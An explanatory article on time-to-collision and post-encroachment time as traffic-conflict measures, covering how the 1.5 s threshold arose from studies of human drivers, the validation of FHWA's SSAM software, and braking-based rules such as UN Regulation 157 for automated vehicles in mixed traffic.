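# Time-to-Collision and Post-Encroachment Time as Safety Measures for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic

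## What time-to-collision and post-encroachment time measure

Time-to-collision (TTC) and post-encroachment time (PET) measure, in seconds, how close road users came to hitting each other. A lower value means a closer call. Traffic researchers compute both from the positions of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, recorded by video, drones or laser scanners. They then choose a threshold and count every encounter below it as a conflict. They can use the number of conflicts to get an idea of how safe a junction or vehicle is without waiting for crashes.

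Researchers have worked this way since the 1970s, and they now apply the same two measures to automated vehicles, which a computer system drives. Most of these vehicles operate in mixed traffic, where they share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. The usual thresholds came from studies of human drivers, but an automated vehicle may react at a different speed and follow programmed rules about how much room to leave. Whether the thresholds still separate dangerous encounters from normal ones depends partly on what is being measured.

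### Why researchers count near misses

The US Federal Highway Administration explained in the foreword to *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) why crash records are a poor measure of safety. Crashes are infrequent and random, so the records take a long time to show that a road needs repair or redesign, and they cannot be used to assess a design that nobody has built yet.

Islam and Das (2026), in *HERMES*, quote 39,254 deaths and about 6.18 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2024, but the records at any single intersection are sparse and tend to lack the details of movement and behaviour that would explain what led up to the impact. A crash also has to happen, be reported and be mapped to a location before it can inform a decision. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, point out that misjudged gaps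 and aggressive turns can go on for years at an intersection before they show up in crash statistics. Automated vehicles have an even shorter crash history, and Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, give the scarcity of crash data as a reason why researchers often evaluate these vehicles on simulated trajectories.

A surrogate safety measure is a number computed from the movements of road users and used in place of crash counts. Its use rests on the assumption that near misses arise in similar ways to crashes and are far more common. Researchers have to check this assumption against crash records, for instance with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from near misses to crashes.

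FHWA describes a conflict as a situation in which two road users will probably collide unless one of them takes evasive action. Its example is a vehicle that cuts across two lanes to reach a left-turn bay, forcing another to brake. Salah and colleagues place conflicts on a scale between the ordinary interactions of normal traffic and near misses, which are conflicts severe enough to deserve a review. Since nobody collides in any of these, an observer needs a way to measure how close the road users came to colliding.

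### One vehicle behind another

Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use a scale of danger*, proposed the time until collision as the unit for such a scale. TTC is the time left until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and path. When one vehicle follows another in the same lane, this is a simple division:

TTC = gap ÷ closing speed

The gap is the distance from the rear of the leading vehicle to the front of the following one, and the closing speed is the follower's speed minus the leader's. If a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) is 10 m behind a car travelling at 10 m/s, the closing speed is 5 m/s and the TTC is 10 ÷ 5 = 2.0 s.

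If both cars travel at the same speed, the gap never closes, so TTC is infinite however short the gap is. When two cars travel at 15 m/s with 5 m between them, the second car covers those 5 m in a third of a second, and its driver could do very little if the leader braked. TTC does not reveal this tailgating until the speeds begin to differ. Time headway, the interval between two vehicles passing the same point, does reveal it, but Abdel-Aty, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Advances and Applications of Computer Vision Techniques in Vehicle Trajectory Generation* that headway correlates only weakly with crashes and does not distinguish aggressive driving from a real conflict. TTC does not reflect how severe the collision would be, either. A car closing at 20 m/s on another 40 m ahead also has a TTC of 2.0 s.

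TTC has a value at every instant, so researchers usually summarize an encounter by its minimum TTC, the lowest value reached. This minimum depends directly on reaction time, because TTC falls by one second for every second that neither car changes speed. If the follower in the example above brakes at once at 6 m/s², TTC starts to rise immediately and the minimum is 2.0 s. If the same driver brakes just as hard but one second later, the gap has already shrunk to 5 m and the minimum is 1.0 s. The one-second difference comes entirely from the delay. A system that reliably responds sooner than a person could therefore start from a lower TTC and still have as much time to brake, which is the basic reason for doubting that one threshold suits both.

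### A shared spot, crossed twice

PET, which Allen, Shin and Cooper (1978) introduced in *Analysis of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, needs neither speeds nor a forecast. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared spot and another arriving there:

PET = arrival of the second road user − departure of the first

Suppose a pedestrian crosses in front of a car and leaves the shared spot 3.0 s into a recording, and the car enters it at 4.2 s. The PET is 1.2 s.

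TTC is a forecast that a computer can update continuously as road users approach each other, while an analyst measures PET once, after the encounter. Salah and colleagues point out that TTC can therefore trigger a warning or a braking system during the encounter, whereas PET comes too late to help anyone involved. But TTC assumes constant speed even when a driver has already begun to brake, so, as Islam and Das note, it can raise a false alarm about an encounter that the driver has under control. It can also miss a danger that current speeds and directions do not yet reveal, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

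PET has a limitation too, because it does not record how the road users arrived at their separation. In the example, the car reached the spot at 4.2 s and the PET is 1.2 s, whether the car approached at a steady speed or would have arrived at 3.1 s if its driver had not braked hard. Westhofen (2026) makes a similar point about emergency stops in *Criticality Metrics*, a catalogue of measures for automated driving: a vehicle that brakes sharply and then has to accelerate again may reach the spot so late that the PET is high even though the encounter was highly critical.

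Some encounters have no PET. The measure requires one road user to leave the shared area before the other arrives, so it does not apply when both are inside at once or when a pedestrian stops short of the vehicle's path. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) therefore uses PET only for participants who crossed in front of the vehicle, and TTC both for them and for those who approached and stopped. When one car follows another, every point of the lane is shared, and PET becomes little more than a time gap. Abdel-Aty and colleagues consider PET less valid for car-following and better suited to crossing paths.

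### Crossing and merging paths

Dividing the gap by the closing speed works only along a single line, so researchers call it one-dimensional TTC. At a junction, the two paths meet at an angle and there is no single gap to divide, so TTC has to be calculated from predictions of where each road user will be. In Westhofen's general formula, TTC is the smallest time from now at which the predicted distance between the two is zero, or infinity if that never happens. Li and colleagues project the outlines of both vehicles forward, instead of points, and take the earliest moment at which the outlines overlap. This is two-dimensional TTC, and the simple division is the special case in which both vehicles travel along one line.

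When two cars cross at right angles, their paths share a rectangle of road. Suppose that, at their present speeds, the first car would occupy that rectangle from 2.0 to 2.6 s from now, and the second from 2.4 to 3.1 s. The two periods overlap, so the cars are on a collision course, and the TTC is 2.4 s, when they would touch. If the second car were travelling slightly slower and would enter the rectangle at 2.7 s, the periods would no longer overlap. TTC would jump from 2.4 s to infinity, although the cars would miss each other by only 0.1 s.

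Predicted PET fills this gap. It is the time that would pass between one road user leaving the shared spot and the other reaching it if the forecast held, which is 0.1 s in this example. Like TTC, it is available before either road user arrives. *PRISA* (2026), a proposal for monitoring intersections with roadside laser scanners, treats it as the forward-looking version of PET.

Merging combines crossing and following. Two vehicles first approach a common lane at an angle, and they may collide if they reach the joining point together. Once both are in the lane, one follows the other, and time-to-collision is again the gap divided by the closing speed. Gettman and Head's report for FHWA, *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models*, therefore gives separate definitions and algorithms for crossing, merging and following traffic. The report deals with vehicles and lists pedestrian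 collisions among the types that its measures do not represent.

Li and colleagues compared one-dimensional TTC with a three-dimensional version that models the vehicle's motion in more detail. In their simulations, the one-dimensional version could be off by about 20% when TTC was below 1.5 s, and by as much as 300% above that. The larger error matters less, since a TTC of many seconds is not a conflict under either calculation. But a 20% error turns 1.4 s into about 1.7 s, which can move an encounter across a threshold of 1.5 s and change the number of conflicts a study reports.

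### The same name for different formulas

Green complained in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate* that driving researchers define their measures inconsistently and that some papers do not state which definition they use. His clearest example is headway. Highway engineers usually measure it from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, while human factors researchers measure from the rear of the leader to the front of the follower. For cars 4.7 m long travelling at 96 km/h, the same spacing gives a headway of 1.0 s measured rear to front and about 1.17 s measured front to front.

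Green identifies two open choices in estimating TTC, which are whether to include acceleration and what to assume about the paths. Including acceleration can change the result greatly. In the first example, with a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 5 m/s, TTC at constant speed is 2.0 s. If the leader is braking at 2 m/s², including this in the formula reduces TTC to about 1.5 s. For the two cars 5 m apart at equal speed, TTC at constant speed is infinite, but if the leader is braking at 5 m/s², the version with acceleration gives 1.4 s. Researchers call this version modified TTC, though a table of results may not clearly distinguish it from TTC at constant speed.

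Subtracting the wrong vehicle's length can distort TTC. Abdel-Aty and colleagues subtract the follower's length from the distance between the two positions in their TTC formula, but the leader's length in their formula for required deceleration. The correct choice depends on which point of the vehicle the position marks. If it marks the front bumper, the leader's length is correct. The mistake hardly matters between two cars of similar length, but it matters when a car follows an 18.3 m tractor-trailer. If their front bumpers are 28.3 m apart and the closing speed is 5 m/s, the true gap is 10 m and TTC is 2.0 s. Subtracting the car's length of 4.7 m instead gives a TTC of 4.7 s, so the conflict is missed.

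PET is only a difference between two times, but it also varies with how the analyst defines the shared spot. Suppose the analyst in the pedestrian example replaces the spot with a larger area, whose boundary lies 1 m further along the pedestrian's path and 2 m nearer to the car. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s leaves this area about 0.7 s later, and a car at 10 m/s enters it 0.2 s earlier. The PET falls from 1.2 s to about 0.3 s, although the movements are the same. Westhofen notes that if the area is drawn generously, even a PET of zero does not necessarily mean there was a collision.

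Some studies calculate PET instead of observing it. *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* defines PET as the interval between departure and arrival, but computes it as a distance divided by the vehicle's speed. The two values are equal if the vehicle holds that speed. If it slows down to let the pedestrian finish crossing, as automated vehicles are programmed to do, the real interval is longer than the calculated one.

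All of this makes it risky to apply one study's threshold to another. If a researcher finds more encounters below 1.5 s among automated vehicles than an earlier study found among human drivers, the difference may come from the driving or from the formula. To find out which, the researcher would have to measure both groups in the same way.

### What position errors do

To calculate TTC or PET from camera or laser scanner data, software has to detect each road user, track it from frame to frame and convert its position in the image into a position on the road. Each step adds some error. TTC depends on both the gap and the closing speed, and position errors affect both because software usually calculates speed from the change in position between frames. If a tracker places a car 0.1 m too far back in one frame and 0.1 m too far forward in the next, a tenth of a second later, the car appears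 to be moving 2 m/s faster than it is. Smoothing the trajectory reduces such errors but seldom removes them.

An error in the measured closing speed affects TTC more when the vehicles are approaching each other slowly. With the same 10 m gap and an error of up to 0.5 m/s, a true closing speed of 5 m/s gives a calculated TTC between 1.8 and 2.2 s, which is tolerable. At a true closing speed of 1 m/s, the true TTC is 10 s, but the calculated value can be anywhere from 6.7 to 20 s. For a small fixed error in speed, the error in TTC is roughly proportional to the gap divided by the square of the closing speed, so TTC becomes unstable when the vehicles' speeds are nearly equal.

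This instability is mostly harmless when the gap is long, because the values stay far above any threshold, but it can create false conflicts when the gap is short. For example, two cars standing 2 m apart at a red light have an infinite TTC. If jitter in the positions briefly produces an apparent closing speed of 1.5 m/s, TTC drops to 1.3 s and the stationary queue is counted as a conflict. One bad frame is enough to set the minimum TTC, so some analysts prefer a low percentile of the TTC values.

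PET depends only on when the two road users pass the shared spot. A position error of 0.5 m shifts the arrival of a car at 10 m/s by 0.05 s but the departure of a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s by 0.33 s, so most of the uncertainty in PET comes from the slower road user. Calculating PET does not involve dividing by a speed difference, so PET does not become extremely large when that difference is close to zero, as TTC does. Islam and Das cite a 2026 comparison by Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau in which automatically derived PET was generally more robust than TTC, although neither was as reliable as the values from ground-truth trajectories.

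Losing track of a road user distorts the measures more than a small error in position does. If a vehicle hides a pedestrian from the camera, or the software swaps two people's identities, the recorded arrival can belong to the wrong person. Salah and colleagues observe that these failures tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first, which is also where the measures matter most. An automated vehicle can record its surroundings with its own sensors, whereas much of the evidence on human drivers comes from roadside cameras and drones, so comparisons between the two can mix differences in driving with differences in measurement.

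### Measures of duration and braking

Minimum TTC does not measure how long TTC stays below the threshold, so a dip lasting a tenth of a second can give the same value as one lasting three seconds. Time-exposed TTC is the total time that TTC spends below the threshold during an encounter. Time-integrated TTC also accounts for how far below it TTC falls, by adding up the difference between the threshold and TTC over that time. Required deceleration, often abbreviated DRAC, is the braking a follower needs to avoid hitting a leader who holds a steady speed. It equals the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap. TTC is 2.0 s both for the car closing at 5 m/s over 10 m and for the one closing at 20 m/s over 40 m, but the first needs to brake at 1.25 m/s², which is gentle, and the second at 5 m/s², which is hard.

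## How the usual thresholds were set by studying human drivers

Neither formula contains a threshold, so researchers have to choose one. For TTC the usual choice is 1.5 s, while PET studies use values from about 1 to 5 s. Researchers settled on these values between the 1970s and the 1990s, mostly by watching people drive. They checked a threshold against trained observers' judgement, the moment drivers brake, or the number of crashes at the same place. Human reaction time affects each check differently.

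### What trained observers regarded as serious

The earliest conflict counts did not measure time in seconds. Researchers at the General Motors Research Laboratories began formal studies in the late 1960s, and in the technique that grew out of them, observers stand at an intersection and note strong braking and evasive manoeuvres. FHWA reports that critics object mainly to the subjectivity of these observers. On one severity scale from the 1970s, for example, the lowest grade was precautionary braking when the risk was minimal, a higher grade was rapid braking with no time for a steady, controlled manoeuvre, and the top grade was an emergency action followed by a collision. An observer using such a scale grades the driver's response and has to judge by eye whether there was ample time.

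Hayward proposed TTC as a way to detect near misses objectively. Hayward studied pairs of vehicles driven by ordinary motorists at urban intersections and argued for using the minimum TTC. This gave researchers a measure, but they still needed to know the value below which an encounter becomes dangerous.

In the Swedish conflict technique, developed by Christer Hydén, a traffic researcher at Lund University, observers watch drivers, cyclists and pedestrians at an intersection. Whenever someone brakes or swerves to avoid a collision, the observer estimates that person's speed and distance from the collision point at that instant. Dividing the distance by the speed gives the Time to Accident, which is in effect TTC at the moment the evasive action begins. The technique originally counted a conflict as serious if this time was 1.5 s or less.

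By the time of his 1987 thesis, Hydén had replaced the fixed threshold of 1.5 s with one that rises with speed, because a faster driver needs more time to stop. A driver who brakes at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h needs a Time to Accident of about 1.0 s to stop before the collision point, so 1.5 s leaves half a second to spare. From 90 km/h the same driver needs about 1.8 s, so 1.5 s is too little.

In the summer of 1983, conflict researchers from twelve countries met in Malmö to try out their techniques on the same traffic. They spent three days at each of three intersections, two without signals and one with. Richard van der Horst, a Dutch researcher, calculated TTC from video recordings and compared it with the observers' scores. He concluded that trained observers apply a TTC cut-off of about 1.5 s fairly consistently.

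The 1.5 s threshold therefore reflects human judgement about human driving. People normally begin to slow down well before TTC gets that low, so a driver at 1.4 s has usually noticed something late. If an automated vehicle that responds quickly reaches 1.4 s, it may also have detected something late, or its programmers may have intended that margin.

Hydén's measure is less sensitive to this problem than minimum TTC because it is measured from the moment evasive action starts. The reaction is over by then, and the rest of the manoeuvre depends mostly on the tyres and brakes, which are the same whoever is driving. But an observer has to see when the evasive action begins, and that moment may be unclear when a computer adjusts the vehicle's speed slightly several times a second.

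### The moment drivers start to brake

A second way to set the threshold is to find out how late people are willing to brake. Van der Horst asked drivers to approach a stationary mock-up of a car and start braking at the last moment when they thought they could still stop. He measured TTC when braking began and the lowest TTC during the stop. A TTC in traffic well below the values from such a test suggests that the driver did not let it fall that low on purpose.

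This approach produces higher thresholds than the observers' 1.5 s, partly because it includes the time before the brakes come on. If drivers want to start braking at least 2.5 s before a collision and take 1.0 s to react to an unexpected obstacle, they need to notice it at a TTC of 3.5 s or more. Researchers who design collision warnings have used values of around 4 s for similar reasons. A computer that reacted in 0.3 s could detect the obstacle at 2.8 s and still brake at the same point. The difference of 0.7 s is entirely reaction time, which the rules for automated vehicles include as a separate term in a braking formula.

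The 2.5 s in this example also partly reflects human drivers, because it includes time for the gentle braking they prefer and a margin for misjudging distance. An engineer could shorten both for an automated vehicle, but passengers might dislike harder braking, and sensors also make errors in measuring distance. Drivers in a braking test know that they will have to brake, so the test tends to underestimate the delay before braking on a real road.

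Allen, Shin and Cooper adopted PET because they distrusted braking as evidence of conflict. Researchers following the General Motors approach relied on brake lights, but some drivers touch the brakes out of habit and others collide without braking at all. The three researchers studied drivers turning across oncoming traffic and measured PET, which does not require judging whether anyone braked.

Reaction time still affects how an analyst should interpret a PET, because the same value can leave enough room to stop with a short reaction time but not with a longer one. Suppose a car approaches the shared spot at 10 m/s and would arrive 1.2 s after the first road user leaves, which gives a PET of 1.2 s. If the first road user had stalled there instead, the car would have been 12 m away when the spot should have become free. A driver who takes 1.0 s to react travels 10 m before braking and has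 only 2 m left, but even braking at 8 m/s² takes more than 6 m. A system that reacts in 0.5 s has 7 m left and can just stop in time.

Allen and colleagues introduced PET, but FHWA credits Hydén with the research behind the use of a PET threshold. This credit is a little odd, because Hydén's Swedish technique grades conflicts mainly by Time to Accident and speed. The origin of the PET cut-offs is less clear than that of the 1.5 s TTC threshold, which may be one reason they vary so much more.

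### Agreement with crash counts

Observers and braking tests show what people regard as dangerous, but people can misjudge danger. A stricter check is to count conflicts at several places and see whether those with more conflicts also have more crashes. Hydén's group compared serious conflicts with police-reported injury accidents and calculated ratios for converting between the two.

In the 1970s, Michigan's highway department added a left-turn phase to the signals at five intersections in Grand Rapids and studied conflicts and accidents before and after. It found no correlation between the change in conflicts and the change in accidents. With so few intersections, random variation in accidents may well have hidden a real correlation.

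FHWA found about 20,000 conflicts for each crash in its study of signalized intersections. This ratio depends on drivers' reaction time because it reflects how often people fail to respond soon enough. If automated vehicles failed half as often in the same encounters, there would be 40,000 conflicts per crash, and a researcher who used the human ratio would predict twice as many crashes as occurred. The human ratio could also predict too few crashes. A vehicle that reacts in a fraction of a second to everything it detects, but occasionally fails to detect a hazard, might have few conflicts but more crashes per conflict than a human driver.

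A crash-based threshold is in principle the easiest of the three to redo for automated vehicles, because it does not depend on anyone's idea of what looks dangerous. However, it requires a large number of crashes, and researchers use surrogate measures to avoid waiting for crashes to happen.

### How SSAM made the values into defaults

The Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM) is software that FHWA funded to count conflicts automatically. It reads vehicle trajectories from a traffic simulator, so an engineer can compare two junction designs before anyone builds either. When it came out, it could use files from four simulators: AIMSUN, Paramics, TEXAS and VISSIM.

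SSAM takes each vehicle's path from the next ten seconds of the simulation. It moves the vehicle along this path at its current speed to where it would be 1.5 s later, and draws a rectangle for its outline. If the rectangles of two vehicles overlap, the software shortens the projection by a tenth of a second at a time until they no longer do, which gives the TTC. It repeats this at every time step and keeps the lowest value. Because the paths come from the simulation, the projection includes each vehicle's upcoming turns, which a camera beside a real road cannot record in advance.

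Once a pair of vehicles has met the TTC condition, SSAM measures PET as the time until the second vehicle reaches a position that the first one occupied. If this takes more than 5 s, SSAM discards the encounter. A low PET alone does not qualify an encounter, so SSAM does not count two cars that cross half a second apart without ever being on a collision course.

FHWA's sources for the 1.5 s default are Hayward's paper and a 1994 article by Sayed, Brown and Navin, who simulated conflicts at intersections without signals. FHWA adds that safety researchers do not generally consider conflicts above 1.5 s severe enough to record in a field study. Defaults tend to become the standard, although users can enter other values and some have lowered the TTC threshold for the automated vehicles they simulate.

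The software also changed how the 1.5 s threshold is used. Gettman and Head, whose report came before SSAM, pointed out that a roadside observer who judges positions and speeds by eye can hardly observe most of the measures they proposed. The observers in Malmö sorted real encounters into serious and not serious, and 1.5 s roughly described the boundary they used. SSAM applies the same value to simulated drivers in steps of a tenth of a second, with no observer to exclude encounters that are plainly harmless.

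A TTC below 1.5 s is common among cars creeping forward in a queue, but a human observer would not have recorded it. When FHWA tested SSAM on pairs of junction designs, it discarded events below 16 km/h, along with simulated crashes. In several designs, the discarded events made up more than two-thirds of everything the software had found.

### How well SSAM's conflicts matched crash records

For the field validation, the researchers modelled 83 four-leg signalized intersections in British Columbia in VISSIM. They simulated the morning peak hour five times at each one and ran SSAM with its default thresholds. They compared the average number of hourly conflicts with at least three years of insurance records, excluding single-vehicle crashes and those involving pedestrians or cyclists. On average, an intersection had 56.4 simulated conflicts per hour and 38.2 real crashes per year.

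The main test compared two rankings of the intersections, one by conflicts and one by crashes. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that they put the intersections in the same order, and 0 that they had nothing to do with each other. FHWA ran the same test with daily traffic volume in place of conflicts:

| Crash type | Correlation with SSAM conflicts | Correlation with traffic volume |
|---|---|---|
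| All types | 0.463 | 0.788 |
| Rear-end | 0.473 | 0.798 |
| Lane-change | 0.469 | 0.712 |
| Crossing | too few conflicts to test | 0.499 |

The correlations with conflicts are statistically significant, but traffic volume predicted crashes better than conflict counts did. Regression models gave a similar result, with an R² of 0.41 for the best model based on conflicts and 0.68 for the model based on traffic volume. In the conflict model, crashes are proportional to the number of conflicts raised to the power 1.419, so an intersection with twice as many conflicts would have about 2.7 times as many crashes.

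Busy intersections have more conflicts and more crashes, so a more demanding test is whether SSAM can find the ones that are dangerous for their traffic volume. The researchers identified 20 such intersections from crash records and 12 from simulated conflicts, and only one was on both lists. Two randomly drawn lists would have shared about three. The researchers also ranked all the intersections by how far their conflicts and crashes exceeded the expected numbers, and the correlation between the two rankings was practically zero (0.001 by one method and 0.033 by another).

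The most obvious failure was in crossing traffic, which accounted for about 20% of the crashes but only 0.2% of the conflicts. SSAM found about two rear-end conflicts per hour for every yearly rear-end crash, but only about 0.01 crossing conflicts per hour for every yearly crossing crash. The same 1.5 s threshold evidently corresponds to very different levels of risk in the two cases, at least in this simulation.

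FHWA suspected that the PET limit was partly responsible. A driver who brakes abruptly and gives up a left turn may not complete it until several more cars have passed. The PET is then more than 5 s, so SSAM drops the encounter even though the driver made an emergency stop. The agency wrote that, in hindsight, PET may be inappropriate for screening out conflicts. The same problem could arise with any automated vehicle that stops and waits a long time before going.

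The thresholds do not explain all of this. VISSIM's creators designed it to study traffic flow, and its simulated drivers sometimes drove through a car that had stopped halfway through a lane change. When they accepted gaps of 3 s in oncoming traffic, so many crashed that the researchers raised the gap to 5 s, which probably removed many crossing conflicts as well. The simulation covered only the morning peak, while the real crashes happened at all hours. Daily traffic averaged 25 times the peak-hour volume but ranged from 20 to 51 times, so the morning peak represented daily traffic less well at some intersections than at others.

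*Field validation for surrogate safety assessment methodology (SSAM) using a multi-purpose micro-simulation* (2006), a University of British Columbia thesis, had already found that the number of conflicts varied considerably with the simulation settings. The choice of simulator can matter even more. FHWA ran five of the 83 intersections through all four programs. For the evening peak at one intersection, SSAM counted 214 conflicts with VISSIM, 485 with Paramics, 619 with AIMSUN and 4,652 with TEXAS. The highest count is about 22 times the lowest, a larger difference than any reasonable change to the threshold would produce.

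The validation therefore tested a simulator and two thresholds together. Because it used only the default values, it cannot show whether 1.0 s or 2.0 s would have matched the crashes better. Vasconcelos, Neto and colleagues, in *Validation of the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model for Assessment of Intersection Safety*, write that practical experience with SSAM is limited and that there is no consensus on its results. The same seems true of the evidence for its defaults. The 1.5 s threshold has reasonable support as a summary of what observers consider serious, but much weaker support as a predictor of crashes.

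### How much thresholds vary

Researchers used different thresholds long before automated vehicles gave them another reason to change them. A TTC threshold corresponds to a distance that grows with the closing speed. With a threshold of 1.5 s, two vehicles closing at 5 m/s are in conflict when they are less than 7.5 m apart, and two closing at 20 m/s when less than 30 m apart. Whether these two conflicts are equally dangerous depends on the road, what the drivers expect and how hard they are willing to brake.

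*A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) notes that a TTC of 3 s could be dangerous between vehicles travelling fast on a highway, but need not be when drivers cooperate in a lane change or slow down for an urban intersection. Similarly, a PET of 2 s could easily lead to an accident between cars on crossing paths, but is not unusual among cyclists. In experiments, individual drivers have also differed in the TTC they consider critical.

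Researchers have no standard procedure for choosing a threshold. Jiao and colleagues write that if researchers know which encounters were dangerous, they should pick the threshold that identifies them most accurately. Usually nobody has labelled the encounters, so researchers rely on rules of thumb or on extreme value theory, where they look for a cut-off beyond which the data behave as the theory requires. That can yield a different threshold for every site.

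PET thresholds vary enough to change a study's conclusions. Salah and colleagues give a general threshold of up to 6 s. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact...* (Bello, Comert and colleagues, 2026) uses 2 s in a simulation of automated and human-driven vehicles at signalized intersections. A car that reaches the shared spot 4 s after another has left it would fall within the 6 s threshold and SSAM's 5 s threshold, but not the 2 s one. For TTC, the same simulation uses the usual 1.5 s for all vehicles, but also requires them to be closing at more than 2 m/s, which excludes most cases of vehicles creeping forward in a queue.

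Human drivers vary widely in the risks they take. Bello and colleagues simulated four temperaments, from cautious drivers who keep an average headway of 2.0 s to aggressive ones who keep 0.81 s, and found that baseline risk was 13 to 18 times as high for the most aggressive drivers as for the most cautious. A threshold that suits human drivers in general may therefore misclassify many encounters between particular drivers.

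### The case for one common threshold

There are good reasons to hesitate before letting each study choose its own threshold or giving automated vehicles a separate one. If one study counts conflicts below 1.5 s among human drivers and another counts those below 1.0 s among automated vehicles, the second may report fewer conflicts only because its threshold is lower. A developer who was free to choose the threshold could also make a vehicle look safer without changing how it drives.

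A threshold can be useful for comparisons even when it is too high or too low. FHWA designed SSAM to test whether relative differences in conflicts indicate which of two designs is safer under the same traffic demand. If a 1.5 s threshold counts too many harmless encounters, it may do so about equally for both designs. Bello and colleagues accept that the right threshold is unsettled and that the ratio of conflicts to crashes is not fixed, so they report each result as a difference from a matched simulation without the disturbance they are studying.

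This defence works best when both sides of the comparison involve the same kinds of drivers. It is weaker when one side is human and the other automated, because the error may then differ between them. A follower 15 m behind a slower vehicle and closing at 10 m/s has a TTC of 1.5 s. If the follower starts to brake after 0.5 s, 10 m remain and it must brake at 5 m/s², which is hard but possible. If it starts after 1.0 s, only 5 m remain and it must brake at 10 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage on a dry road. Under the same threshold, each case counts as one conflict, although the risk is higher in the second.

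The appropriate threshold depends on who has to react. In mixed traffic the other party is usually human, and a fast computer in one vehicle does not shorten the reaction time of a person in another. A threshold based on human drivers is therefore appropriate when a human driver has to respond to an automated vehicle that brakes suddenly ahead or turns across the driver's path. A lower threshold is plausible mainly when the automated vehicle must respond, for instance when it follows another vehicle, and even then only if it has detected the danger.

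Salah and colleagues list TTC as applicable to both automated and human-driven vehicles, citing a 1994 work by van der Horst and Hogema. This is sensible, since a gap and a closing speed do not depend on who is driving, but a threshold of 1.5 s may not mean the same thing for both. Researchers can keep the advantages of a common threshold by reporting every encounter below 1.5 s and stating which road user had to react. Anyone who prefers a lower cut-off for automated vehicles can then apply it to the encounters in which the automated vehicle had to react.

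## Rules written for automated vehicles: the UN lane-keeping regulation and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Rules written for automated vehicles account separately for reaction time and braking time, which a threshold of 1.5 s combines. The United Nations and the European Union have both set TTC limits that rise with speed, and engineers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, have proposed a minimum following distance that allows for sudden braking by the vehicle ahead. All of these rules are based on the distance a vehicle needs to brake.

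### The latest moment to brake

Suppose an automated vehicle approaches a slower one that holds its speed. Call the closing speed v, the reaction time ρ and the deceleration b. During the reaction time the gap shrinks by v × ρ. Braking then brings the closing speed down to zero in v ÷ b seconds, at an average of v ÷ 2, so the gap shrinks by another v² ÷ 2b. The vehicles avoid touching only if the gap was at least as long as these two distances together. Dividing by v turns the gap into a TTC:

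lowest TTC = ρ + v ÷ 2b

The reaction time counts the same at every speed, while the braking term doubles when the closing speed doubles. With hard braking at 6 m/s², the limits are:

| Closing speed | Reaction time 0.35 s | Reaction time 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.77 s | 1.92 s |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 1.18 s | 2.33 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 2.02 s | 3.17 s |

For the faster reaction time, the limit reaches 1.5 s at a closing speed of 13.8 m/s, or about 50 km/h. Below that speed, a fixed threshold of 1.5 s gives false alarms. For example, a vehicle closing at 5 m/s with a TTC of 1.2 s counts as a conflict, although it could wait another 0.4 s before braking and still avoid a crash. Above 50 km/h, the same threshold misses some dangerous encounters. An encounter at 20 m/s with a TTC of 1.7 s does not count as a conflict, although braking can no longer prevent the crash.

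With a reaction time of 1.5 s, the limit is above 1.5 s at every closing speed. A driver who noticed the danger only at a TTC of 1.5 s would start braking just as the cars collided. The old 1.5 s threshold therefore makes sense for human drivers only if they have already noticed the danger by then, as in Hydén's technique.

The figure of 50 km/h assumes that an encounter is dangerous only when hard braking would come too late. Many people would also call an emergency stop dangerous. If an encounter counts as dangerous whenever the vehicle needs to brake harder than 3 m/s², the limit reaches 1.5 s at a closing speed of only 25 km/h, and a fixed threshold of 1.5 s misses some dangerous encounters at any higher closing speed.

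The derivation also requires the vehicle ahead to hold its speed. Suppose the follower travels at 30 m/s and the leader at 20 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.35 s and braking at 6 m/s², the follower needs a gap of about 12 m. If the leader starts braking at 3 m/s² as the reaction time begins, the follower needs about 24 m.

### Cut-ins under UN Regulation 157

The values of 0.35 s and 6 m/s² come from *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer and control speed for long periods without input from the driver, who has to take over on request. They can operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited the systems to 60 km/h, but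 the version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h.

In a cut-in, another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. The system must avoid a collision if TTC is greater than v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 s when the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane marking. This applies only if the other vehicle is travelling at a steady speed, slower than the automated vehicle, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s by then. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a summary of later amendments, mentions no change to the cut-in formula and describes a 2025 supplement that mainly restricts lane changes.

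The 0.35 s is only part of the system's reaction time, because it starts when the tyre is already 0.3 m over the marking. The system has had at least 0.72 s to detect the movement by then, so the full allowance from the first visible movement is at least 1.07 s. This weakens any direct comparison between the two columns of the table, because a person who needs 1.5 s from first noticing a car drift sideways would also have used part of that time before the tyre reached the reference point.

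The formula sets a minimum that manufacturers have to guarantee, and does not mark the point at which a cut-in becomes dangerous. If a car cuts in at a closing speed of 10 m/s and a TTC of 1.0 s, the cut-in rule does not require the system to prevent the crash, although a more general clause requires it to avoid any collision that it safely can. A researcher who used the formula as a conflict threshold would count only encounters at or past the last moment for hard braking, and miss many that trained observers consider serious. The regulation separately defines imminent collision risk as any situation that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot resolve.

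For ordinary following, the regulation uses a time gap instead of TTC. The minimum for a car rises from 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 s at 60 km/h, and national rules apply above that speed. At 54 km/h the minimum gap is about 23 m, so the system would have to drop back from the 5 m gap in the earlier tailgating example.

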